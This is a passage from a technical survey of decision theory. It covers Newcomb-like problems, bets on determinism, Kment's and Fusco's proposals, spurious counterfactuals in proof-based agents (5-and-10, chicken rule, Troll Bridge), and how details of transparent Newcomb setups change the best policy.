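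The second defender had assumed a perfect predictor for simplicity. The critic fairly objected that this was a different problem, since in MacAskill's version a bomb is extremely unlikely, but not impossible, for an agent who would take the left box. The critic then allowed a perfect predictor for the sake of argument and asked what would happen if a cosmic ray struck the agent's brain just as she reached for the right box, making her grab the left one. The second defender answered a similar question by distinguishing two senses of "can". In a deterministic world, the agent can physically do only one thing. But in the sense that matters for choosing, she can take either box whatever the forecast was, and the forecast depends on her choice.

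A third participant thought the defenders' answers were misleading, because the critic had asked about the situation with the bomb and they had described situations without one. Under UDT, the agent's life in the situation with the bomb hardly matters, because that situation has almost no weight compared with the others.

Literal readers take "there is a bomb in the box" as a fact that rules out every situation without a bomb. Followers of FDT and UDT treat it as an observation that determines which part of her policy the agent is carrying out, and they still count the situations without a bomb. If the predictor can err, both sides can agree that this agent burns if she takes the left box. They disagree about whether the situations without a bomb should affect her choice.

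### Bets on the past and the laws

An agent who holds the bomb's location fixed and supposes that she takes the left box must also suppose that the predictor made a mistake, which is easy to imagine. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, designed bets in which the past and the laws of nature replace the predictor. If determinism is true, yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature together allow the agent only one action today, with no possibility of error.

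Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives a version of one of these bets. An agent who is certain of determinism is deciding whether to raise her arm. P is the claim that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, guarantees that she won't raise it. The payoffs are:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Keep it down | wins $1 | loses $10 |

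If she raises her arm, P is false and she loses $1. If she keeps it down, P is true and she wins $1. Ahmed and Kment conclude that she should keep it down. But she can't affect the past or the laws, so a follower of CDT gives P the same probability p whichever act she supposes:

- Raise the arm: p × $10 − (1 − p) × $1 = $11p − $1.
- Keep it down: p × $1 − (1 − p) × $10 = $11p − $10.

Raising her arm is $9 better than not raising it for every value of p, so she raises it and loses $1, although she knew that everyone who raises an arm in this bet loses.

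On the philosopher David Lewis's account, someone who asks what would have happened if she had acted differently keeps the past as it was until shortly before the act. A small "miracle", an event that breaks the actual laws, then changes the act. The trouble arises because the agent therefore imagines raising her arm after a past that, given the laws, ruled this out, and imagines winning $10 for it.

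Other philosophers keep the laws fixed and let the whole past differ slightly. This gives Ahmed's answer here, because P would be false if the past were suitably different. But Kment shows that rewording the bet creates the same problem for this view. P is now the claim that the laws, combined with the state the universe *actually* had yesterday, guarantee that she keeps her arm down. Imagining a different past no longer affects P, because P is about the actual one. So if she keeps the laws fixed, the probability of P is again the same for both acts, and raising her arm again looks $9 better.

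Gallow, as mentioned earlier, tries to keep both claims. He accepts each separately, but denies that they together imply a single situation in which the laws and the beginning of the universe are both unchanged. In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Schwarz objects that this leads to strange betting advice. On Gallow's view, the agent should accept a $1 bet that the laws hold and a $1 bet that the initial conditions were as she believes, but it is unclear what she should do if offered a single bet that combines them.

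### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga used bets of this kind to prove a more general result. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2022) opens with two questions. If an agent cares only about speaking the truth and is confident that some deterministic theory is true, must she say yes when asked whether it is true? And if she faces a problem like Newcomb's, in which two-boxing causally dominates one-boxing, must she take both boxes? People who find CDT attractive want to answer yes to both.

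In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2024) sets out Elga's proof with two bets. D is the deterministic theory, and H is the claim that the universe began in one of the ways that, according to D, lead to the agent raising her hand. In each bet, she either raises her hand or keeps it down.

- **The bet on the theory.** If she raises her hand, she wins a prize if D is true. If she keeps it down, she wins the same prize if D is false. She is confident in D, so it seems that she should raise her hand.
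- **The Newcomb bet.** She gets $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever she does, and an extra $1,000 if she keeps her hand down. H is about the past, so keeping her hand down dominates.

The proof shows that the same probabilities can't support both choices. In a slightly simplified form, it goes like this:

1. If D and H are both true, she raises her hand. If D is true and H is false, she keeps it down. So D and H can't both be true on the supposition that she keeps it down, and D can't be true without H on the supposition that she raises it.
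2. Raising her hand is the better choice in the bet on the theory only if D is more likely to be true, supposing that she raises it, than D is to be false, supposing that she keeps it down.
3. Supposing that she raises her hand, D can be true only if H is. So H is at least as likely as D.
4. Supposing that she keeps it down, H can be true only if D is false. So H is at most as likely as the falsehood of D.
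5. It follows that H is more likely on the supposition that she raises her hand than on the supposition that she keeps it down.
6. But then raising her hand is the better choice in the Newcomb bet too, if the million is large enough compared with the extra $1,000.

An agent who accepts the bet on the theory must keep believing D whichever act she supposes she performs. Under D, raising her hand and keeping it down require different beginnings of the universe. So the past seems to vary with her act, and she has the one-boxer's reason to raise her hand.

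The proof covers every *suppositional* theory, in which the agent supposes each act in turn and weighs each outcome by its probability on that supposition. EDT is one of these theories, but its followers can avoid the problem by refusing to two-box. Elga concludes in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that causal decision theorists must either answer no to one of the two questions or abandon suppositional theories.

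James Joyce, who defends CDT, has suggested that in such bets the agent should consider only the cases in which D is false. If D is true, he argues, one of her two acts is impossible for her, so she doesn't really have a decision to make. Kment objects with a bet on determinism itself. Betting on determinism wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. Someone who followed Joyce's reasoning would bet against determinism for the sake of $1, even if she were almost certain that it was true.

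### Probabilities that move during deliberation

Fusco accepts the proof but denies that it refutes CDT. An agent can face the two bets with the same probabilities and still act on different probabilities, because her confidence in what she is about to do changes as she deliberates. This changes what she thinks a predictor foresaw.

In one of Fusco's examples, a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay at home or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left her $10 in Hoboken if it foresaw that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it foresaw that she would go. She starts out 75% confident that she will stay. Staying is then worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 and going is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75, so she leans towards staying. This makes her more confident that the money is in Hoboken, and she stays.

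Suppose instead that a richer predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it foresaw that she would stay, and that $5 is waiting for her in Secaucus either way. This is a Newcomb problem, and going is worth $5 more than staying however confident she is that she will stay. She leans towards going, becomes more confident that the predictor foresaw this, and goes. She starts with the same probabilities in both problems but acts on different ones. Fusco thinks the same can happen in Elga's bets. In the bet on the theory, the agent can become confident of H as she moves towards raising her hand, while in the Newcomb bet she can become confident that H is false as she moves towards keeping it down.

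The dilemma doesn't return when the agent faces both bets at once. If the prize in the bet on the theory is $2,000, keeping her hand down no longer dominates, so a follower of CDT may raise it. If the prize is $100, keeping her hand down still dominates, and she gets the extra $1,000.

When the agent supposes an act, Fusco holds fixed the current probability of anything the agent is certain the act can't affect. That probability may still change as deliberation continues, and Fusco allows larger changes than many theories of deliberation do. The woman in Hoboken may take the bus for the $15, although going looks worse at first, because it will look best once she is confident that she will go.

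This reply is incomplete. Suppose the agent is 90% confident in D. If supposing that she raises her hand changes neither the probability of D nor that of H, then H must be at least 90% likely, because raising her hand is compatible with D only if H is true. But the same reasoning about keeping her hand down implies that H is at most 10% likely. These can't both be true at any stage of deliberation, so either the laws or the past must vary with the act she supposes. Fusco declines to say which, on the grounds that the agent can decide what to do without knowing. That seems right for the New Jersey problems but wrong for the bet on the theory. By steps 1 to 5 of the proof, raising her hand is the better choice in that bet only if supposing it makes H more likely, so she will never have reason to prefer it if she keeps the past fixed.

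### What an oracle's news leaves open

The setup can also include news about the future. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow discusses agents with foreknowledge, which is knowledge of future events that is caused by those events. An honest oracle might provide it. Gallow argues, contrary to many philosophers, that foreknowledge creates no new problems for CDT as long as the agent holds fixed whatever her choice doesn't causally affect and is careful about what it does affect.

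In one of Gallow's cases, someone offers the agent a bet that wins $100 if a fair coin lands heads and loses $50 if it lands tails. Before she decides, an oracle tells her that the coin will land tails. If she still gives each side a 50% chance when she imagines betting, she values the bet at $25 and accepts it, even though she knows she will lose. Gallow thinks she imagines betting in the wrong way. Her choice doesn't affect the coin, so the coin should land tails in the imagined situation too. She then expects to lose $50 and refuses the bet.

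What the oracle said doesn't always stay fixed when the agent imagines choosing differently. Suppose there are two presents under a Christmas tree, one for the agent and one for her sister, and one contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. The agent has a sticker to put on either present, and the oracle tells her that the present she puts it on will be the one with the toy. Gallow holds the contents fixed because Santa has already packed the presents. If the agent's present contains the toy and she imagines putting the sticker on her sister's, she should imagine that the present with the sticker contains the coal. What the oracle says may then be different too, because it depends on what will happen. On this view, the sticker makes no difference to who gets the toy, so paying for the right to place it would be a waste, even if the agent is tempted to put it on her own present.

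Facts that depend on the agent's choice may vary even if she already knows them. In another case, she can flip a white coin with nothing at stake, or a black coin that lands heads two times in three and wins her $90 on heads or loses her $90 on tails. The oracle tells her that the coin she flips will land tails. She may think that flipping the black coin is a sure loss, and if she flips it, she does lose $90. But if she flips the white coin, the oracle was talking about the white coin, and the black one would still have been a good bet, worth $30 on average.

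If b is her confidence that she will flip the black coin, flipping it is worth (1 − b) × $30 − b × $90 = $30 − $120b. A follower of CDT should flip the black coin if b is below 25% and the white one if b is above 25%, so once she becomes confident that she will flip one coin, she should flip the other. Gallow considers this a real problem for CDT, but an old one. Gibbard and Harper's story about Death has the same structure. Death waits in whichever city, Damascus or Aleppo, he predicted the agent would go to, and the more confident she is of going to one city, the better the other looks.

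Sometimes the agent should stop relying on her foreknowledge altogether. If an oracle tells her that she will take $1 when she could have $100, Gallow thinks she should still take the $100. As she reaches for it, she should become more and more confident that the oracle was wrong or that she misremembered what it said. She may have known before she chose that she would take the $1, but that didn't make it inevitable.

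Under Gallow's rule, Ruth holds fixed that the million is in box B, because her choice doesn't affect it, and allows that the predictor could be wrong. The rule is harder to apply to Ahmed's bets. Her choice affects neither the past nor the laws, but she can't imagine acting differently while holding both fixed.

### Weighing evidential and causal advice

Kment does keep both. He first rejects the idea that an agent should choose the act with the best causal effects. Suppose the world will improve tomorrow if either the agent or Mary presses a button today, and Mary is certain to press hers in the evening. If the agent presses first, her press will cause the improvement, but this gives her no reason to press, because the world will improve anyway. Kment thinks the agent should instead ask which outcome each act leads to, given all the facts that her decision doesn't affect.

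The past and the laws are among these unaffected facts, so she must hold them fixed together. She assesses each act on the assumption that the unaffected facts, whatever they are, leave that act possible, without imagining a miracle or a past that she knows to be false. Only her opinion about what those facts are may vary. In Ahmed's bet, she is certain of determinism, so if the past and the laws leave it possible for her to raise her arm, P must be false. Raising it is therefore worth −$1. By the same reasoning, keeping it down is worth $1, so she keeps it down.

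In general, Kment's value for an act is a weighted average. If Det is the claim that the unaffected facts settle which act she chooses, the formula comes to this:

```
value of A = w × (value of A under EDT, given Det)
           + (1 − w) × (value of A under CDT, given not-Det)
```

The weight w is the probability of Det on the assumption that the unaffected facts leave A possible. For example, an agent might face the closed-box problem with a 99% accurate predictor and think box B is as likely to be full as empty. If she is certain of Det, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. If she is certain that Det is false, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000.

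If she gives Det a probability of 50% and, given Det, considers both acts equally likely, there is a 75% chance that the unaffected facts leave one-boxing possible. A third of that chance comes from the cases where Det is true, so w is one third. It is also one third for two-boxing. The values are then:

- One-boxing: ⅓ × $990,000 + ⅔ × $500,000 ≈ $663,333.
- Two-boxing: ⅓ × $11,000 + ⅔ × $501,000 ≈ $337,667.

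On the same assumptions, she should one-box if she gives Det a probability above about 0.2%. Few people are that sure their choices aren't determined, so on Kment's compromise, one-boxing will often be the right choice.

The formula also produces a jump. Suppose the agent is certain that the unaffected facts give one of the two acts a chance of 99%, then 99.9%, then 99.99%, without settling which one she chooses. Two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead throughout. Once she becomes certain that these facts settle her choice, one-boxing is $979,000 ahead. Kment replies that her opinions jump too. She must be certain of Det for the assumption that she *can* one-box to imply that she *will*, and so that box B is probably full.

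His account also has a surprising result for an agent who has to say whether a deterministic law is true. In his example, she thinks there are three possibilities:

- The law is true, and the law and the past guarantee that she denies it (60%).
- The law is true, and the law and the past guarantee that she affirms it (10%).
- The law is false, and nothing guarantees either answer (30%).

If she can affirm the law, the 60% possibility is ruled out, and she would be right with probability 10/40, or a quarter. If she can deny it, the 10% possibility is ruled out, and she would be right with probability 30/90, or a third. Kment concludes that she should deny a law that she is 70% confident is true. He finds this plausible on reflection, but readers who share the intuition behind Elga's question about speaking the truth may see it as a reason to reject his view.

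Ruth's difficulty returns when the boxes are open. If the predictor can err, both parts of Kment's formula favour taking the extra $1,000, because Ruth can see the million and neither act is evidence about it. But if the past and the laws guarantee that the forecast is correct, and Ruth is certain of this, the unaffected facts rule out two-boxing, since box B is full. She can't assess two-boxing on the assumption that those facts leave it possible, because she is certain that they don't, so the formula gives two-boxing no value at all.

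## Whether the dependence can be derived without false results

Kment's formula leaves two-boxing without a value once Ruth is certain that she can't do it. An agent that reasons by proof, like Nesov's, has the opposite problem. Once it can prove that it won't perform an act, it can prove that the act would earn any amount. It may then prove an absurd claim about the act and reject the act for that reason, which makes the claim true. A claim that is true only because the agent won't do what its "if" clause describes is called a *spurious counterfactual*.

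### Five dollars or ten

In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent that wants only money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the agent and its world as two programs that can refer to each other's code. In outline:

```
def U():
    return 10 if A() == 10 else 5

def A():
    search for a long time for proofs of sentences of the form
      "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
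      where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if a proof turns up with x > y: return 5
    else: return 10
```

The agent receives whichever amount it takes. If its proof search is long enough, it always takes the $5, although one would expect it to find no proof with x > y and take the $10 by default.

The reason is Löb's theorem (1955). By this theorem, if Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can prove "if P has a proof in PA, then P is true", then PA can prove P. PA can therefore prove the quoted statement only for sentences P that it can prove anyway, which is surprising because one might expect it to prove the statement for every P. If P is a contradiction, the quoted statement amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, so PA could prove its own consistency only if it were inconsistent. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points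 out that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. For a game between two agents, *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) words it as "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate." In general, let S be the sentence "if S has a proof, then P is true", and suppose that S has a proof. PA can check that proof, so it can prove both S and "S has a proof", and from these it can prove P. Since PA proves that if P has a proof, then P is true, P is true. This argument shows, within PA, that if S has a proof, then P is true, which is what S states. So PA proves S, and P follows.

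For the agent with the two bills, let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The derivation goes like this:

1. Suppose P has a proof that is short enough for the agent to find.
2. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent finds a proof with x > y and takes the $5.
3. The world then pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half has a false "if" clause and is true as well.
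5. So if P has a proof, P is true. PA can establish this by inspecting the two programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

P is true and the agent's reason for believing it is valid, so the agent has made no logical mistake. More time to think wouldn't help, since a longer search only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they rigged this agent slightly, because it takes one act if it finds a suitable proof and the other by default. A more even-handed agent would look for any proof about the acts' payoffs and then take the better act. Its choice would depend on the order in which it searches. Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014) works out how, for an agent that tries the possible payoffs of each act in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove.

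Suppose the agent first looks for a proof that taking the $5 bill pays 5, and for the $10 bill, first looks for a proof that taking it pays 0. If PA proved that the agent leaves the $10, PA would also prove that taking the $10 pays 0. The agent would then record 0 and leave the $10. So a proof that it leaves the $10 would make it do so, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. If the agent tried 10 first for the $10 bill, a proof that it leaves the $10 would lead it to record 10 and take the bill, so the argument would fail. The argument also fails if the agent doesn't know its own search order. If it still worked, Benson-Tilsen notes, the same steps would prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would contradict itself.

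*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) shows how an agent could search in the wrong order by accident. (cousin_it is Slepnev's name on LessWrong.) In the example, the agent receives a proof from a separate program and acts on it if it is valid. The program looks only for a proof that the $5 is best. By Löb's theorem it finds one, and the agent takes the $5. Suppose instead that nobody is trying to mislead the agent, but the world runs a long calculation before it pays out the $10. The genuine proof has to follow that calculation, so it becomes longer. The spurious proof can skip it, because the agent never takes the $10. An agent that looks first at acts with short proofs may then find the spurious one.

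Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a little uncertainty would help. Some people hope it would, because no agent can be sure that its hardware will do what its code requires. But an agent that is confident of going left can imagine going right only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits, and it expects a damaged agent to fare badly in other ways, which would be a bad reason to always go left. Making the agent occasionally act at random would give it real experience of each act, but that experience could mislead it. Someone applying for a job as a security guard might get away with a single random theft that an interviewer could not foresee, but she would not get the job if she were the kind of person who steals.

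### Playing chicken

In 2011, Nesov and Slepnev found a way to block the spurious proof. Slepnev presented it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that can tell it whether any given sentence has a proof, and it follows three steps:

1. If PA proves that the agent won't perform some act, it performs that act immediately.
2. Otherwise, it finds a payoff for each act that PA proves would follow from the act. (If some act has no provable payoff, it gives up.)
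3. It performs the act with the highest payoff.

The first step is the *chicken rule*. Assume that PA is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true. Then PA can never prove that this agent won't take the $10, because the agent would respond by taking it and PA would have proved a falsehood.

That is enough to rule out the spurious payoff. PA can prove from the world's code that taking the $10 pays 10. If it also proved that taking the $10 pays 0, it would prove that the agent doesn't take it, which PA can't do. So the only payoff the agent can find for the $10 is the correct one. In Slepnev's example, Newcomb's problem, the agent finds $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so it takes one box.

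Benson-Tilsen studied agents with finitely many acts, an oracle and a known search order. He showed that such an agent must start each list with a payoff at least as high as any possible one, or there is a world in which it misses the best act. Starting the lists this high has the same effect as the chicken rule, because an act that PA had ruled out would look as good as an act could be, and the agent would perform it.

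The rule makes the agent deliberately sabotage its knowledge of itself, and Benson-Tilsen isn't sure the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. No real machine has such an oracle. Slepnev's earlier version used a limit on proof length instead, but he was unhappy that nothing in the world's code determined what the limit should be. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. In the obvious version, the agent performs any act that has probability zero, but this may only raise the act's probability to something infinitely small.

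Slepnev's argument also requires the correct payoffs to be provable from the world's code alone, without examining how the agent reasons. That may not be possible if the payoffs depend on *why* the agent acts.

### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, a post that presents results by Sam Eisenstat, describes such a world. An agent would like to cross a bridge. A troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, which in the first version means that the agent's own logic is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and taking a slower route through the stream is worth 0. The agent looks for every payoff that it can prove for each act, and chooses the act with the highest one. Agents of this type take the $10 in the 5-and-10 problem. Here, though, the agent can reason as follows:

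1. Suppose I cross.
2. Suppose also that PA proves that crossing pays −10.
3. I cross only if PA proves that crossing pays 10 or 0. So PA proves two different payoffs for something I do, and PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if PA proves that crossing pays −10, crossing does pay −10.
6. By Löb's theorem, crossing pays −10.

The agent takes the slower route. This is understandable in an agent that acts only on proofs, since PA can't prove its own consistency and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. But it is odd that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up, when it ought to be unsure.

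With probabilities, this certainty leads to a clear mistake. The second agent's chicken rule makes it cross if it assigns crossing a probability of zero. Otherwise, it compares expected values. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. A sensible agent that gave this a one-in-a-million chance would value crossing at 0.999999 × 10 − 0.000001 × 10 = 9.99998. But the second agent can go through nearly the same proof as before. If crossing provably yields −10, it would never cross based on expected value, so it would cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. It therefore values crossing at exactly −10. It would still refuse to cross if being blown up lost it only a millionth of a point.

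The post considers an agent that sometimes crosses at random and uses *logical induction*, a way of giving mathematical sentences probabilities that improve with further thought. The troll counts a random crossing as dumb too. This agent might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 points each time, then find the proof and, despite that experience, never cross again.

A commenter thought the reasoning was sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent agent can do that. The reply was an analogy with chess. A player considering an unusual move shouldn't think "I would have to be mad to play this, so I would play the rest of the game badly". She can't tell whether the move is mad until she has worked out what it leads to, and to do that she has to assume she is still sane. The reply is convincing, at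 least for the second agent, whose only reason to fear that it is mad is the proof.

*Troll Bridge* describes a dilemma in which agents with the chicken rule refuse to cross the bridge, while agents without it are vulnerable to the spurious proofs of the 5-and-10 problem, which are much more common.

### The shortest proof

Another idea is to let the agent prove anything but trust only the shortest proof. Garrabrant conjectured that Y is a genuine consequence of doing X if "if X, then Y" has a much shorter proof than "if X, then not Y". The idea is attractive because a spurious proof usually requires deriving what the agent will do, which can take a long time. In 2011, a commenter suggested a similar test to Slepnev, who replied that he could defeat it by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

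*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* contains a more telling case, in which nobody has tampered with the formal system:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1: return 10 if PA is consistent, else 0
    else: return 5

def A():
    if PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10": return 1
    else: return 2
```

PA is consistent, as nearly every mathematician believes, so act 1 ought to pay 10. But PA proves that it pays 0. To see why, let T be PA together with the supposition that the agent performs act 1 and doesn't get 0. Then T can prove each of the following:

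1. PA is consistent, because otherwise act 1 would have paid 0.
2. The agent's search succeeded, because otherwise it would have performed act 2. So PA proves that act 1 pays 10.
3. PA can check the successful search, so it also proves that the agent performs act 1 and gets 10.
4. Since PA is consistent and proves this, it can't refute the supposition. So T is consistent.

T has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that, so T is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes the supposition, and so proves "if the agent performs act 1, it gets 0".

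PA can't prove that act 1 pays 10, because it can't prove its own consistency, and if it were inconsistent, the agent would perform act 1 and get 0. PA therefore proves only the wrong answer, so the agent performs act 2 and gets 5.

If the agent searches only for proofs up to some length n, PA can prove both answers, but the wrong one has a far shorter proof, whose length grows only in proportion to the number of digits in n. Any proof of the right answer must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would find it and perform act 1. An agent that trusted the shortest proof would therefore conclude that act 1 yields nothing and that arithmetic would be inconsistent if it performed act 1.

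The fault lies in step 2, which reasons from the act back to the search that led to it. This inference is valid, and an observer who saw the agent perform act 1 should make it. But an agent considering act 1 wants to know what would follow from the act, not what search must have preceded it. In a causal diagram, Pearl's do( ) operation blocks inference from an act back to its causes by cutting the arrows that lead into the act. According to the post, nobody has a good equivalent for logic.

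*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to repair the idea by replacing the simple comparison with a measure of distance based on proof length, but an update to the post reports that Eisenstat found a counterexample to that as well. *Counterfactual Induction*, another attempt, builds proof length into a variant of logical induction, and had to generalise the notion of probability to do so. It gives definite answers about what happens in impossible worlds, which is some progress, but a definite answer can still be wrong, as the agent that turned down 10 points shows.

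### The slip of paper

An agent can also find dependence where there is none. The commenter who proposed removing the agent from the world and leaving holes needed a test for which parts to remove. An obvious test is whether a part is equivalent to the agent, meaning that the two programs reduce to the same thing when evaluated. But a program without input reduces to its output. If the agent is going to answer "No", it is equivalent to the word "No", and so to every "No" in the world. To imagine answering "Yes", the agent would have to imagine every one of those changing to "Yes" too.

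Suppose an old slip of paper in a drawer reads "No", and whoever wrote it had never heard of the agent. A rich eccentric will pay the agent $1,000,000 if the slip reads "No", but charges $1,000 for answering "No" to an unrelated question. An agent that counts the slip as part of itself will compare:

- Answer "No": $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $999,000.
- Answer "Yes": the slip would read "Yes" too, so $0.

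The agent answers "No" and wastes $1,000. Because it answers "No", the slip really is equivalent to it, so the test gives it no reason to reconsider. The same thing happens in the 5-and-10 problem, where the agent's choice makes its bad reason true.

Equivalence is too weak a test, because the slip of paper passes it. It is also too strong, because it excludes predictors that agree with the agent only most of the time, such as a driver who reads faces with 99% accuracy. Comparing whole policies instead of single answers would exclude most slips of paper, though not one with the agent's whole policy written on it. This comparison would also exclude a predictor that had worked out only how Ruth responds to a full box.

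The commenter suspected that it matters how one proves the equivalence. In Nesov's `world2()`, the agent knows that the predictor's program gives the same answer as its own before it knows what that answer is. It can match itself to the slip only by first proving that it will answer "No". A sound agent that follows the chicken rule can't prove this, so it would never match itself to the slip. The commenter also thought that an agent might sometimes avoid such false matches, but called this protection flimsy.

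One possible rule is to accept a match only if the agent can prove it without examining its own decision. A commenter suggested a similar condition for Slepnev's payoffs, but thought it was sufficient, not necessary. However, an agent has to study its own code to recognise a differently written copy of itself, and nobody has said exactly where studying the code ends and working out the decision begins.

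### Where the dependence comes from

Those who keep the setup fixed avoid all of these mistakes. A follower of CDT takes the $10, crosses the bridge if arithmetic is probably consistent, and ignores the slip, because her choice doesn't causally affect arithmetic or the slip. But she also ignores the predictor for the same reason.

FDT can do as well as CDT in these cases and still one-box if its diagram has an arrow from Fiona's output to the forecast and none to the consistency of arithmetic or to the slip. But the slip and the forecast may look alike to an agent that has to draw the arrows itself.

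Nesov's view, on which the agent infers the dependence, and counterfactual nonrealism, which uses the same logical conditionals, are the most vulnerable to false proofs. Both seem to need the chicken rule, and therefore have to address the Troll Bridge problem. Supporters of policy-dependent source code can do without the rule, since they don't hold the agent's code fixed. But a troll could still punish an agent whose imagined code contained an arbitrary exception.

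A remedy similar to Leong's, which considers a *different* agent, is available here. Benson-Tilsen notes that if the world responds only to what an agent does, the agent could prove what each possible policy would earn in its place. The results would be correct, and there would be no contradiction to exploit. In *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, the agent also reasons about constructed agents, so a claim about one of them isn't a claim about the agent itself. This solves the 5-and-10 problem, but it works only if someone has marked every place where the other agent is to be substituted, which nobody has done in `world2()`. Benson-Tilsen kept the harder method because he wanted to understand agents that can recognise their own copies.

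Banning self-fulfilling proofs altogether would also be unwise. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that read each other's code before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. One of these, DupocBot, cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each must first prove that the other will. If there is a short enough proof that they cooperate, they find it and cooperate, and a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that they do cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues verified their framework with Lean 4, a program that checks proofs.

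The circular reasoning is the same as in the 5-and-10 problem, but DupocBot uses the proof to determine what the other program will do, while the agent with the two bills uses it to assign a value to an action it will never take. A satisfactory derivation would have to allow the first use and prevent the second. It would have to value the $10 at 10 even for an agent that already knows it will take the $5, and still do so if someone lengthened the world's calculation. It would have to work out the consequences of an act without inferring that the agent must have gone mad to choose it. It would also have to connect Ruth to a predictor whose program looks nothing like hers, but not to a slip of paper that happens to agree with her. Nobody yet has a method that does all this without an oracle or a diagram drawn by someone else.

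## How small details of the setup change what the agent controls

An agent can choose well in a Newcomb-like problem if it has a correct diagram of what depends on what. But descriptions of these problems often leave out details that the diagram needs, such as which choice the predictor forecasts, how often it errs and how it makes its forecast. Changing one of these details can turn the worst policy into the best one, and one change gives the predictor a rule that it cannot always follow.

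### Which choice does the predictor forecast?

Under the standard rule for the transparent problem, the predictor fills box B if and only if it forecasts that the agent would take one box if she saw box B full. Each of the four policies then leads to exactly one outcome. A simpler rule is to fill box B if and only if the agent will take one box. If the box is closed, the two rules are equivalent, because the agent sees the same thing whether it is full or empty. If the box is open, what she does may depend on what the predictor puts in it, so the predictor has to find contents that match the choice they lead to.

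Here is how each policy fares under the simpler rule:

| Policy | If box B is full | If box B is empty | Outcomes that fit the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | takes one box, which fits | takes one box, so it should have been full | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | takes both, so it should have been empty | takes both, which fits | $1,000 |
| One-box only if full | takes one box, which fits | takes both, which fits | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
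| One-box only if empty | takes both, so it should have been empty | takes one box, so it should have been full | none |

The last row describes the contrarian. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an article in an online reference work, points out that no predictor can follow the simpler rule for everyone, because of agents like her. Even a predictor that knows her policy perfectly has no correct way to fill the box. Allowing it a few mistakes doesn't help, since a predictor that is right about 99% of other agents would still be wrong about her every time.

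If an agent one-boxes only when the box is full, the predictor can fill the box or leave it empty and be correct either way. If it fills the box with probability r, her policy is worth r × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × $1,000, which is less than $1,000,000 unless r is 1.

Under the standard rule, the same policy guaranteed the agent the million, and with a perfect predictor it was exactly as good as always one-boxing. Always one-boxing is safer under the simpler rule, so a follower of UDT has a reason to take even an empty box and leave the $1,000 behind, because her readiness to do so ensures that the box won't be empty.

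The commenters on *"Fake Options"* used another rule, in which the predictor fills box B if and only if it forecasts that the agent would take one box on seeing it *empty*. With a perfect predictor, the policies then earn:

- Always one-box: $1,000,000.
- Always two-box: $1,000.
- One-box only if full: $1,000.
- One-box only if empty: $1,001,000.

The contrarian gets nothing under the standard rule but does best of all under this one. She would leave the $1,000 if the other box were empty, so the predictor fills that box, and she then takes both. Even a follower of UDT should take both boxes on seeing the million here. So if Ruth knows only that a perfect predictor fills the box for people it expects to one-box, she doesn't know enough to choose.

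### A predictor that sometimes errs

Arbital returns to the standard rule and gives the predictor an imperfect record. The predictor has been right in a couple of dozen games but not in a thousand, or it is right 99% of the time but not 99.9%. If the predictor could never err, an agent who sees a full box and considers taking both would have to condition on something visibly impossible, which the article treats as a distraction.

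Let e be the probability that the predictor is wrong about how the agent would respond to a full box. Before she looks, the two main policies are worth:

- One-box only if full: (1 − e) × $1,000,000 + e × $1,000 = $1,000,000 − e × $999,000.
- Always two-box: (1 − e) × $1,000 + e × $1,001,000 = $1,000 + e × $1,000,000.

One-boxing on a full box is the better policy as long as e × $1,999,000 is less than $999,000, which means that e is below about 0.49975. The predictor needs to be only slightly better than a coin toss. (If the agent would also leave the $1,000 beside an empty box, the limit is 0.4995, the same as in the closed-box problem.)

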